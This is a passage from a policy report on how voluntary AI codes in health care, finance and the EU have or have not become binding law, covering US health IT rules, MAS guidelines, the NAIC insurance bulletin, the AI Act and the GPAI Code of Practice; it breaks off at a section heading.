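The American health care pledge of December 2023 did not become a regulation, although a regulation appeared within a day of it. On 14 December the White House's *Delivering on the Promise of AI to Improve Health Outcomes* (2023) announced that 28 health care providers and insurers had made voluntary commitments on buying and using AI safely. AI developers had made similar commitments to the White House earlier that year. The health companies aligned their pledge with the FAVES principle (fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe). According to McDermott Will & Emery's *Healthcare Providers and AI Companies Commit to Safe AI Use*, the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, led and organised the initiative.

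A day earlier, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had announced a binding rule on algorithms in health record software. HHS (2023) said the rule would let clinicians assess algorithms for "fairness, appropriateness, validity, effectiveness, and safety", the same five qualities in the same order.

This is not good evidence of hardening, because HHS proposed its rule eight months before the companies signed the pledge. The proposal, published in the Federal Register (2023) in April, included a part on decision support and predictive models. The White House also described the commitments as building on the department's work. Any borrowing therefore went from the regulator to the pledge. The two also covered different organisations, because the rule applied to developers of health record software and the signatories were hospitals and insurers that use it.

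The rule worked through the certification of health record software by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a part of HHS. Hospitals need certified software to take part in some programmes under Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme mainly for older people. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) calls the certification programme voluntary, but few large vendors could do without it. By HHS's count, certified software supported care at more than 96 percent of hospitals.

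From January 2025, a certified product that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give its users 31 facts about the tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists among them who built the tool and paid for it, what data it learned from, its known risks and how well it performed. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. Some of the largest companies had fought the draft, and Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS rule goes into effect after pushback from Epic, Amazon* names Amazon, Google and Epic, the leading supplier of hospital records.

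ONC has now repealed these provisions in a final rule known as HTI-5, which came out on 26 October 2026. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, explains that the rule ends the duties to display the facts, manage the tools' risks, and keep the facts and risk management up to date. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by GAO, the government's audit office, confirms that the repeal takes effect on 28 December 2026. In early December, the AI provisions are still law.

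ONC scaled back much of its original plan but still removed the AI provisions. The proposal would have removed 34 of 60 certification criteria, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, while the final rule removed 14, according to Vaidya (2026) in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. ONC removed the AI provisions despite opposition from a large majority of the public comments on them, Nonalgorithmic reports.

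The office argued that clinicians rarely opened the information during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms should be left to the FDA and a federal rule against discrimination. The first point is probably right, but clinicians' use is the wrong test of the information's value. Some commenters replied that its real users were the hospital staff who choose, approve and monitor software, and read it before a tool goes live. The last point is even weaker, because the FDA does not review many of these tools as devices. The office estimates savings of $1.55 billion from the whole rule, which does not show what the AI provisions cost.

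Hospitals can still ask for the 31 facts in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. The requirement would then come from each hospital's purchasing terms instead of the law. A large hospital group may be able to insist on it, but a small rural hospital that depends on a single supplier has much less leverage.

### The Joint Commission's guidance

With the federal rule about to lapse, the main American attempt to set expectations for hospitals comes from the Joint Commission, a private non-profit organisation that inspects and accredits them. In June 2025 it announced a partnership with CHAI, the coalition behind the 2023 pledge, to write guidance and create a certification programme (Joint Commission, 2025). The announcement's headline refers to driving adoption in more than 80 percent of US health care organisations, but that figure is the partners' potential reach, not the share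 that have adopted anything.

The guidance, published in September 2025, covers governance, privacy, data security, safety event reporting, and risk and bias assessment. *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by the lawyers Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, describes it as non-binding and voluntary. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports that in 2026 CHAI published more detailed playbooks and the Joint Commission launched its certification for hospitals and health systems.

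The Joint Commission's AI guidance could become binding in practice if the Commission made it part of its accreditation standards. Medicare accepts the Commission's accreditation as proof that a hospital meets most of the federal conditions for payment, so most American hospitals would then have a strong financial reason to follow the guidance. On this report's scale, accreditation is a recognised compliance route, and a hospital that loses it has to satisfy government inspectors or find another accreditor.

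The AI certification is separate from accreditation, and a hospital that never applies for it keeps its accreditation and its Medicare payments. Hooper Lundy & Bookman, a health care law firm, says the programme assesses whether an organisation governs its AI well but does not certify individual products. A certified hospital could therefore still be using a poor sepsis alert.

Voluntary codes could also gain legal force through the courts, though more slowly. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), the Illinois Supreme Court let a jury consider hospital accreditation standards when deciding whether a hospital had been negligent. A patient harmed by an algorithm could similarly cite the 2025 guidance as evidence of what a careful hospital does. A jury could give the guidance some weight, but it is weaker evidence than an accreditation standard because it is explicitly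 voluntary.

The main objection to this arrangement is that it lets the industry make the rules. CHAI's members include technology companies that sell AI to hospitals and would benefit from guidance that puts the work on hospitals. No legislature voted on the text, and no agency had to publish a draft and answer comments on it, as ONC had to do with its rules. If accreditation later made the guidance compulsory, hospitals would have to follow terms their suppliers had helped write.

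CHAI replies that anyone can join. It says it has nearly 3,000 member organisations, including health systems and patient advocacy groups, and works by consensus. Open membership is a better answer to the charge of secrecy than to the charge of undue influence, since a large software company can assign staff to every working group and a patients' group usually can't. A better defence is that the certification is not binding and that hospitals would have even less guidance without it. The danger would become serious if the guidance entered the accreditation standards, and that would be the time for a public process.

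The repeal of the federal rule also makes the guidance harder to follow. CHAI's playbooks cover overseeing outside suppliers, and to do that a hospital needs to know how a supplier built and tested its tool. After 28 December the federal government will no longer require suppliers of certified software to provide that information.

### Places on the scale

| Code | Place in December 2026 | Conditions present |
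|---|---|---|
| NHS code of conduct (2018, revised 2019) | Still voluntary; the related assessment criteria are a condition of purchase | Existing power; large buyer; precise wording only where older standards supplied it |
| Good Machine Learning Practice (2021) | Supervisory expectation | Existing power; political continuity; a few precise principles |
| US health pledge (2023) | Still voluntary | Existing power, through Medicare |
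| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance (2025) | Still voluntary | None clearly; the power over hospitals belongs to a private accreditor |

Three of the four cases involved existing power, so that power alone cannot explain why only the NHS has a purchasing requirement. The NHS also buys the products, and it can refuse one without a new law. The US government spends far more on health care, but it mostly pays for treatment and leaves hospitals to choose their own software. It influenced that choice through certification rules, which a new administration could rewrite.

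Both countries changed governing party between 2024 and 2025. NHS England shortened its form but kept the requirement, while ONC removed the AI provisions. The difference may be partly because little of the English form is specific to AI. Its questions on security and data protection are based on laws that would still apply without the form, whereas the American provisions were a new requirement that the largest suppliers had opposed from the start.

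## Finance and insurance codes, from 2018

Financial supervisors in Singapore and about half of the American states have adopted the content of earlier AI principles, but only as expectations that carry no penalty of their own. They have stopped there even though finance might seem the industry where codes would become binding fastest, because examiners already work inside the firms.

### Singapore's FEAT principles

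In November 2018 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published fourteen principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT). MAS wrote them with a committee of senior industry figures, according to its announcement, reproduced in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority of Singapore Introduces New FEAT Principles* (2018). The law firm Cleary Gottlieb wrote in *Meet FEAT* (2018) that it believed no central bank or financial regulator had issued such guidelines before.

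Under the principles, a firm should not systematically disadvantage a group of people through automated decisions unless it can justify doing so. It should hold those decisions to at least the ethical standard it applies to human ones, and customers should have a way to appeal. The principles did not include a method for checking whether a bank's loan model disadvantaged any group.

MAS set up the Veritas project to answer that question. In January 2021, a consortium of financial and technology firms published a method for assessing fairness, with two worked applications, according to Theng's *Fairness principles for artificial intelligence and data analytics*. In February 2022 the consortium, by then 27 firms, added methods for the other principles, a checklist for software developers and an open-source toolkit (Mondo Visione, 2022).

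Under the Veritas method, a bank first chooses its own fairness objective. Suppose a bank wants its loan model to approve men and women who would repay at the same rate, and finds from past lending that the model approves 80 percent of the men who repaid and 70 percent of the women who repaid. The bank has to explain the gap or reduce it. If it had chosen to compare overall approval rates instead, the same model might have shown no gap. Veritas made FEAT much easier to check, but because the method has no pass mark, an examiner could only check whether a bank had run a sensible test.

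### The 2026 guidelines

MAS proposed guidelines on managing AI risk in November 2025 and issued the final version on 7 October 2026. They cover every financial institution and every kind of AI. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that firms should meet sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027 and sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* explains that sections 3 and 4 cover oversight and risk management systems, while sections 5 and 6 cover controls over the life of an AI system and the firm's capabilities.

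The consultation draft shows in more detail what MAS has in mind. Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice*, a law firm's analysis of that draft, describes the main steps for a bank:

- The board and senior management take responsibility for AI risk.
- The bank lists everywhere it uses AI and rates each use by the harm a failure could do, the complexity of the system, and how far the bank relies on it without human review.
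- It tests, monitors and documents each system according to that rating.
- It trains the people who build and run the systems.

A tool that summarises meeting notes would rate low on this scale and need little testing. A model that rejects loan applications without human review would rate high, and the bank would need records detailed enough for an independent reviewer to understand and possibly reproduce the model's results.

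Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists the main expectations in the final version, which cover the same topics and include responsibility for AI that a bank buys from others. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that this extends to AI that other companies develop or operate. A bank that runs its customer service on another company's model will want test results from that company, and the contract is the obvious place to require them. In this way, guidance for banks could become a contract requirement for AI developers that MAS does not supervise.

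MAS intended the guidelines to complement the 2018 FEAT principles, according to Baker McKenzie's *MAS publishes consultation paper on proposed guidelines on AI risk management*. But FEAT was only one source. Bird & Bird's *MAS Consults on Proposed Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* also names MAS's existing frameworks on technology risk, outsourcing and model risk, and FinTech Global's *MAS pushes responsible AI use in finance* (2025) mentions a 2024 review of how the main banks used AI. The list of AI uses, on which most of the other steps depend, comes more from the way banks already manage their statistical models than from FEAT.

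### What happens to a bank that ignores them

A bank that ignores MAS guidelines commits no offence and pays no civil penalty. Baker McKenzie's *Consequences of regulatory breach*, written about earlier MAS guidelines on outsourcing and technology, explains that MAS can consider the failure when it assesses how risky the bank is and can require the bank to fix it. MAS can also issue legally binding notices, and breaching one is a crime. For technology risk, it has issued a long set of guidelines and a short notice with a few hard requirements, but it has issued no notice on AI.

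The regulator's use of its general powers can still be expensive for a bank. In 2023, after repeated online banking failures at DBS, Singapore's largest bank, MAS made the bank hold more capital, then barred it for six months from buying new businesses or making non-essential technology changes. Customers could see those failures, and binding rules already covered them. A poorly tested loan model is harder to notice, and it is less clear that MAS would react as strongly to one.

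The law firm Linklaters, in *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions*, called the proposals less prescriptive than the EU's AI Act but likely to require "major compliance uplift exercises". Tan reports that MAS plans to consult again in 2027 on whether financial firms need more guidance on AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

### The American insurance bulletin

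States regulate American insurers, and the state regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In August 2020 the NAIC adopted principles, based on the OECD's, that call for AI to be fair, accountable, compliant with the law, transparent and secure. In December 2023 it adopted a model bulletin that each commissioner can issue to insurers in their state. The bulletin cites the 2020 principles as an appropriate source of guidance.

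Adoption was quick at first and then almost stopped. According to NAIC (2026), the association's official list, 21 jurisdictions issued the bulletin in 2024, three more in early 2025, and Hawaii in December 2025. By 1 May 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had issued it. California, Colorado, New York and Texas have their own rules or guidance. The other 22 states, including Florida, Georgia and Ohio, have neither the bulletin nor their own rules or guidance.

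During the adoption debate, Kathleen Birrane, then Maryland's commissioner, called the bulletin "an interpretive bulletin", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'*. A commissioner who issues it tells insurers how the department interprets laws that already bind them, mainly those on unfair trade practices and unfair discrimination (PropertyCasualty360, 2024), and creates no new offence.

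The bulletin therefore relies on other laws. Suppose an insurer buys software that rejects storm damage claims without anyone reviewing them. State law already requires a reasonable investigation before an insurer refuses a claim, so the insurer can be fined under that law. The bulletin makes it harder for the insurer to blame the software's maker, and it lists the records an examiner will ask for. An insurer that handles every claim properly but lacks the written AI governance programme the bulletin calls for has probably broken no law, though an examiner may look at its claims more closely.

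This makes the bulletin strong only where the older law is specific. Mondaq reported that by spring 2025 there did not appear to have been any significant enforcement action in the states that had adopted it. The bulletin may still have had an effect, because an examiner who privately persuades an insurer to fix a problem leaves no public record.

### From the bulletin to the examination file

In March 2026, twelve states began piloting a set of questions on AI, now called the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, to give examiners a way to check insurers. NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026) records that the states used it in examinations of both insurers' treatment of customers and their finances. *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026), in the trade publication PYMNTS, described regulators as moving AI governance "from the policy manual into the examination file".

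Hilton (2025) reported in *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams* that the questions are optional for regulators. Insurers that receive them have less choice, because pilot states are relying on their existing examination powers, which also keep the answers confidential. Minutes in NAIC (2026) show that the working group was revising its definitions in July to match the bulletin's. It planned to consider adopting the supplement in November 2026.

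Industry trade groups have criticised the project heavily, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. Their reaction suggests that insurers care more about an examiner's questionnaire than about a bulletin. The association has also considered going further, with a model law on AI that state legislatures could pass. It asked for views on one in May 2025, Mondaq reported, and its working group was still discussing next steps late that year.

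### Colorado's statute

In 2021, two years before the bulletin, Colorado passed a law that bars insurers from using outside consumer data, or algorithms that rely on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and several other characteristics. Outside data includes credit scores, shopping habits and social media activity. This law is separate from the state's later general AI law.

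Colorado's statute changes what counts as unfair discrimination. In most states an insurer can defend a pricing factor by showing that it predicts losses. Colorado also considers how the pricing affects each protected group. Suppose shopping habits predict car accidents, but an insurer that prices with them charges Black customers 10 percent more on average when their claims cost only 4 percent more. The insurer could not defend its pricing just by showing that shopping habits predict accidents, because the extra charge is out of proportion to the difference in losses.

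The insurance commissioner implemented the statute through a regulation that took effect for life insurers in November 2023. It requires them to govern and document their use of outside data and to report to the state on their compliance. Amendments in October 2025 extended it to car and health insurers. InsureReinsure (2024) describes Colorado's rules as more prescriptive than the model bulletin. Because the regulation has the force of law, the state can fine an insurer that breaks it, or act against its licence, without first finding a breach of another law.

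Colorado's rules are legally binding, but they are a weak example of a voluntary code becoming law. The 2020 principles may have influenced the statute, since they came first and also warned against discrimination by proxy, but there is no clear evidence that the legislature took its text from them. The statute regulates a particular kind of data and sets its own test for discrimination.

### SR 11-7

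American bank supervisors had guidance that covered many AI systems long before anyone wrote an AI code. In April 2011, after a financial crisis in which banks had trusted faulty models, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk, usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. It defines a model as a method that uses statistics, economics or mathematics to turn data into quantitative estimates. That definition covers machine-learning systems that score borrowers as well as simple formulas.

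Banks were expected to keep a list of their models, record each one's limits, and have each model tested by people who had not built it. The guidance called this "effective challenge", which meant the testers needed enough expertise and enough standing in the bank to get a model changed.

SR 11-7 was never law, and no bank could be fined for violating it, but examiners used it to judge whether banks met their legal duty to operate safely and soundly. An examiner who found an untested credit model could issue a "matter requiring attention", a confidential demand that the bank fix the problem. A bank that left such demands unanswered risked a lower supervisory rating, which could hold up a merger or lead to a formal order. In 2021 the agencies adopted rules confirming that guidance does not have the force of law and that examiners should not criticise a bank for "violating" it, though an examiner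 could still criticise an untested model as an unsafe practice.

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Comptroller's office and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with revised guidance. The new text is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it leaves out generative AI and AI agents on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. This narrowed federal supervisors' main text on models just as banks were adopting those systems. Singapore, by contrast, included them six months later. American examiners can still raise concerns about an unsafe chatbot under the general duty of safety and soundness, but they have no agreed list of what to look for.

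### Britain's decision not to write AI rules

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, has the same kind of power over firms but confirmed in 2025 that it did not plan to use it to make AI rules. It reasoned that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to last, and that its existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. Those rules include the Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the senior managers regime, which makes named executives personally accountable for their part of the business.

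Even without an AI code, the FCA can act against a British insurer whose software wrongly rejects claims, much as a state commissioner can act against an American insurer. Instead of a code, the FCA has offered firms help, including a scheme in which they test AI systems on real customers with its support.

In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the financial authorities for a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed consumers to serious harm. It asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how its consumer rules apply to AI. The committee had a point, because a duty to deliver good outcomes does not specify how much testing by a bank is enough. Executives who are personally accountable for AI systems have good reason to want to know this before something goes wrong.

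### Does finance harden codes fastest?

| Code | First published | Next step | Place in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEAT principles | November 2018 | Guidelines issued October 2026 | Still voluntary; the guidelines become a supervisory expectation from October 2027 |
| NAIC principles | August 2020 | Model bulletin December 2023; first state February 2024 | Supervisory expectation in 24 states and the District of Columbia |
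| SR 11-7 | April 2011 | Examiners applied it as guidance from the start | Revoked; narrower guidance replaced it |

Finance has not been especially fast. The insurance principles took about three and a half years to reach the first state's insurers, and the FEAT principles will have taken almost nine years to become formal expectations. MAS looked at banks' AI before then, so FEAT probably had some influence earlier, but finance still compares poorly with other fields. The US cybersecurity framework became compulsory for federal agencies in three years, and Britain's code for connected devices became law, with fines, in five and a half.

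Supervisors' power to examine firms explains the type of outcome better than the speed. All of the supervisors here already had this power, which lets them press firms to follow guidance without new legislation. It also makes a binding rule seem less necessary. A commissioner who can question an insurer about its algorithms has less reason to spend years getting a bill passed, and firms have little reason to ask for one. The FCA took this reasoning furthest and wrote nothing specific to AI.

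The largest American banks have examiners assigned to them all year round, while an insurer may go several years between full examinations. The insurance commissioners had to write a set of questions before most examiners could check compliance with the bulletin. Supervisors seem to make a code binding quickly only when they already know what to ask, as they did with conventional models under SR 11-7.

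Most of the other conditions were missing. No public disaster had pushed financial regulators to act on AI, and no leading bank is known to have lobbied for binding rules on its rivals. But political continuity mattered. The same party has governed Singapore throughout, and MAS kept building on its 2018 text, while American bank regulators cut theirs back under a new administration.

### Rules that no legislature voted on

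Critics of supervisory guidance object that it lets officials make rules without the consent that lawmaking requires. American agencies normally have to publish a draft regulation and answer comments before it binds anyone, but interpretations and statements of policy are exempt. SR 11-7 was issued under this exemption, and for fifteen years banks treated it much like a regulation. A bank could hardly complain in public, because examiners' findings are confidential, and it had little to challenge in court. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, concluded that bank guidance on risky corporate loans was legally a rule, which the agencies should have sent to Congress.

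Supervisors answer that the legislature has already required banks to be safe and insurers to be fair, and has given officials the job of deciding what that means in practice. Guidance shows firms how supervisors think, and firms would be worse off if examiners applied the same standards without publishing them. The process is also often more open than the objection implies. MAS consulted for more than two months on its guidelines, and NAIC circulated drafts of its bulletin and invited comments.

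The reply works well for the part of the bulletin that explains how claims law applies to software, but less well for the written AI programme, which the unfair-practices statutes do not mention. An insurer can in principle demonstrate compliance in some other way, but few compliance departments will want to try this with their own examiner. Colorado's legislature settled the question of consent by passing a statute, then left most of the detail to the commissioner, who at least had to set it out in a formal regulation.

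## European Union codes, from 2018

Like Colorado, the European Union has passed a law that leaves much of the detail to others, in its case the drafters of voluntary codes. The EU is also the best-documented case of a voluntary AI code becoming law. The AI Act of 2024 takes most of its requirements for risky systems from ethics guidelines that an expert group published in 2019. Most of those requirements do not apply yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed them until at least December 2027.

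### From seven requirements to the AI Act

In June 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, appointed 52 people from companies, universities and campaign groups to a High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, published in April 2019, set seven voluntary requirements for every AI system.

The guidelines came with a draft checklist of questions for developers. More than 350 organisations piloted it in the second half of 2019, and the group published a revised version in July 2020. By then the Commission had decided to legislate. Ursula von der Leyen, who became its president in December 2019, had promised to propose a law on AI within her first hundred days. Instead, she produced a white paper in February 2020 outlining binding rules for high-risk uses. The paper noted that existing law covered several of the seven requirements, but that in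 many sectors no law dealt specifically with transparency, traceability or human oversight.

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. In the explanatory memorandum it stated that it had derived the requirements for high-risk systems from the expert group's guidelines, and it mentioned the pilot in their support. This is the drafting record that Pasqua's claim about the guidelines needed. The final Act also lists all seven requirements in recital 27, part of its non-binding preamble. The binding articles follow the guidelines closely on some points and leave others out:

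| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | Main counterpart in the AI Act | What the Act leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14: people must be able to oversee a high-risk system, override it and stop it | A general duty to protect users' autonomy, beyond a ban on harmful manipulation |
| Technical robustness and safety | Articles 9 and 15: risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Little |
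| Privacy and data governance | Article 10: the quality and origin of training data | Privacy, which stays under data protection law |
| Transparency | Articles 11 to 13: documentation, logs and instructions; Article 50: telling people they are dealing with AI | A general duty to make decisions explainable; Article 86 gives a narrower right |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Articles 10 and 16: checks for bias in data, and accessibility | Consulting the people a system affects while designing it |
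| Societal and environmental well-being | None for high-risk systems | Almost everything; makers of general-purpose models must record energy use |
| Accountability | Article 17: a quality management system | Compensation for victims; the Commission withdrew a separate liability proposal in 2025 |

Article 95 requires the Commission and national governments to encourage voluntary codes of conduct on environmental protection and consultation with affected people, so the parts of the guidelines that legislators would not enact remained voluntary. The Act also narrowed the requirements it kept, since most of the articles in the table cover only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. It gives users of the film recommender almost no protection.

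The law went further than the guidelines on social scoring. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the expert group, had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. He wrote in *Der Tagesspiegel* that pressure from industry had removed the term from the final text, which used "critical concerns" instead. Two months after the guidelines, the group recommended a ban on mass scoring of citizens in a separate report, and the Act now prohibits social scoring outright.

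The postponement matters more for whether the guidelines count as binding. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the start of the high-risk requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The main reasons were that the technical standards explaining how to comply were late and national authorities were not ready.

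The duty of human oversight, for example, does not yet apply, so that part of the guidelines is not yet binding. The clearest exception is the rule on chatbots. The guidelines recommended that AI systems not pass themselves off as human, and since 2 August 2026 the Act has required providers, at the risk of a fine, to design chatbots so that users know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. By December 2027 the high-risk requirements will have taken more than eight and a half years to go from guidelines to enforceable law, about as long as Singapore's banking principles will have taken to become supervisory expectations.

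### A definition from the OECD

The Act's definition of an AI system has a different voluntary source, the OECD's AI principles. The OECD adopted the principles in May 2019 with a definition attached, and revised the definition in November 2023, a month before the EU's negotiators agreed on the Act. The revised definition and the Act's both cover a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The wording is too close to be a coincidence, and the Act's preamble asks for close alignment with the work of international organisations. The two texts probably influenced each other, since most EU countries belong to the OECD and the negotiations overlapped.

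The definition determines who has duties under the Act. The Act covers a model that works out its own lending rule from past loans, but not a spreadsheet that applies a formula written by a bank employee, because the spreadsheet infers nothing. The five OECD principles themselves remain voluntary in Europe.

### The disinformation code

Online platforms went through a similar process with a code that is only partly about AI. In October 2018 Facebook, Google, Twitter and several advertising bodies signed a Code of Practice on Disinformation that they had written themselves. The European Commission found it weak and published guidance on improving it in 2021. According to the Commission's *Code of Practice on Disinformation*, 34 signatories presented a stronger version in June 2022, with 44 commitments and 128 specific measures, including action against malicious deepfakes and safer design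 of the systems that recommend content.

Meanwhile the EU was passing the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create for society, including risks to elections. Twitter left the code in May 2023, seven months after Elon Musk bought the company. When the code gained legal recognition, Twitter was the only major platform outside it, according to Agence Europe's *Code of Practice on Disinformation becomes an integral part*.

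The signatories themselves asked for that recognition in October 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*. The Commission and a board of national regulators endorsed the code on 13 February 2025, effective 1 July. For the largest platforms, full adherence may now count as an appropriate way to reduce the risk of disinformation, according to the news site EUbusiness. Compliance with the commitments also became part of their annual independent audit, according to ANCOM, Romania's communications regulator.

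Before July 2025, a platform that promised to stop paying advertising revenue to sites that spread disinformation, but kept paying it, had only broken a voluntary commitment. Now an auditor must report the failure, and the Commission can use the report in deciding whether the platform has met its legal duty to reduce risk. The maximum fine for breaching that duty is 6 percent of worldwide turnover. Signing the code doesn't prove compliance, but the Commission may count a refusal to take part against a platform that doesn't explain it well.

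The code's weakness is that signatories still choose which commitments to accept, and they accepted fewer as it gained legal weight. In January 2025, as recognition approached, Google told the Commission that it would not build fact-checking into its search results or YouTube. This fits the view of the soft-law defenders Abbott and Snidal describe, who expected parties to promise more when no one could enforce the promise.

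After leaving the code, X (formerly Twitter) was still subject to the law behind it, the Digital Services Act. In December 2025 the Commission fined the company €120 million, partly over its advertising archive and its treatment of researchers who wanted data. The code covers both subjects, but the Commission based the fine entirely on the Act.

### The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

The disinformation code was already in use when the law arrived, but for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, legislators wrote the duties first and ordered the code afterwards. Under the AI Act, every provider must document its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. The Act gives few details of how to do any of this. It gave the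 AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, the job of facilitating a code that would provide them.

Thirteen independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chaired the drafting. Nearly a thousand companies, academics and campaign groups took part, and the chairs published three drafts before the final version of 10 July 2025. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) describes three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers, and the safety and security chapter is for providers of the most advanced models.

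OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed that summer. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and no large Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. Meta refused to sign. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, as saying the code's "over-reach" would throttle the development of frontier models in Europe. Google signed despite complaining that the rules risked slowing European AI down.

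Two developers with equally powerful models have the same legal duty to manage systemic risks, even if only one signed the code's safety chapter. Under Commitment 8 of the code, the signatory must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, monitoring it and providing independent assurance. It must also describe who does what in a Safety and Security Framework, a document much like those that companies had promised at the 2024 Seoul summit. The AI Office then checks whether the company follows that description. The developer that did not sign may organise itself differently, but it has to persuade the AI Office that its arrangement is adequate, without knowing in advance what will be enough.

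Signatories get further advantages. The Commission said it would focus its enforcement for them on adherence to the code, which is more predictable. A company that opts out of a chapter loses the benefit for that chapter, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The law firm Bristows reported that during the first year the AI Office also treated signatories that had not fully implemented the code as acting in good faith. The Commission also takes commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

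The code gives signatories less legal protection than some early accounts suggested. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an analysis from early 2025, held that signatories would be presumed to comply with the Act once the AI Office found the code adequate. In the Digital Omnibus, however, the European Parliament and the Council stated that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and give no such presumption. A harmonised standard, which the EU formally recognises, does give one. So a signatory could follow every measure in the code and still, in principle, lose a case. The AI Office seems very unlikely to fine a company for following the code exactly, but a court would not have to agree with the AI Office.

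The Digital Omnibus also removed the most direct way to make the code binding. The original Act let the Commission approve a code through a formal legal act and give it "general validity" across the EU. The same 2025 analysis compared this with German labour law, where the state can extend a wage agreement to employers that never signed it, and argued that the Commission might impose the code on Meta and other companies that refused to sign it in the same way. The clause's meaning was disputable, and the Commission never used it. Since July 2026 the Commission has only been able to publish an assessment of whether a code is adequate, though it may still write common rules if it finds a code inadequate.

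Even so, officials and lawyers have begun to treat the code like legislation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, interprets Commitment 8 as lawyers interpret statutes, by the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the rule. It then turns the result into a checklist. Companies now have something close to an official commentary on what "risk ownership" requires, although they were free to ignore the code.

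### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, require access to models for testing, order risk reductions, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) from WSGR Data Advisor, published by an American law firm. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that, days before the powers took effect, OpenAI set out how its safety work matched the code.

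The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. More than thirty companies received questions about copyright, mostly because they had not published the summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries. A company that ignores a request can expect a second request and then a fine.

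The requests suggest that the code matters even for companies that never signed it. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, wrote in December that the AI Office expects a provider to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way" (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Act instead requires non-signatories to show another adequate way of meeting their duties under the Act. If Mätzler has described the office's approach correctly, the code is becoming the standard for all providers. This is one lawyer's view, and no court has ruled on the point.

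By late November the Commission was still asking questions. It had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further requests about their recent safety incidents and wanted to know how each company had changed its practices in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). In an open letter supported by two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, three think tanks urged EU leaders to go on to model evaluations and fines where necessary. They also argued that the hardest duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, so the EU needs its own way to check how much computing power providers used and what their tests found. Under Commitment 8, for example, an official can see from a document that a company has appointed a risk owner, but not whether that person can stop a release.

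### The code on labelling AI-generated content

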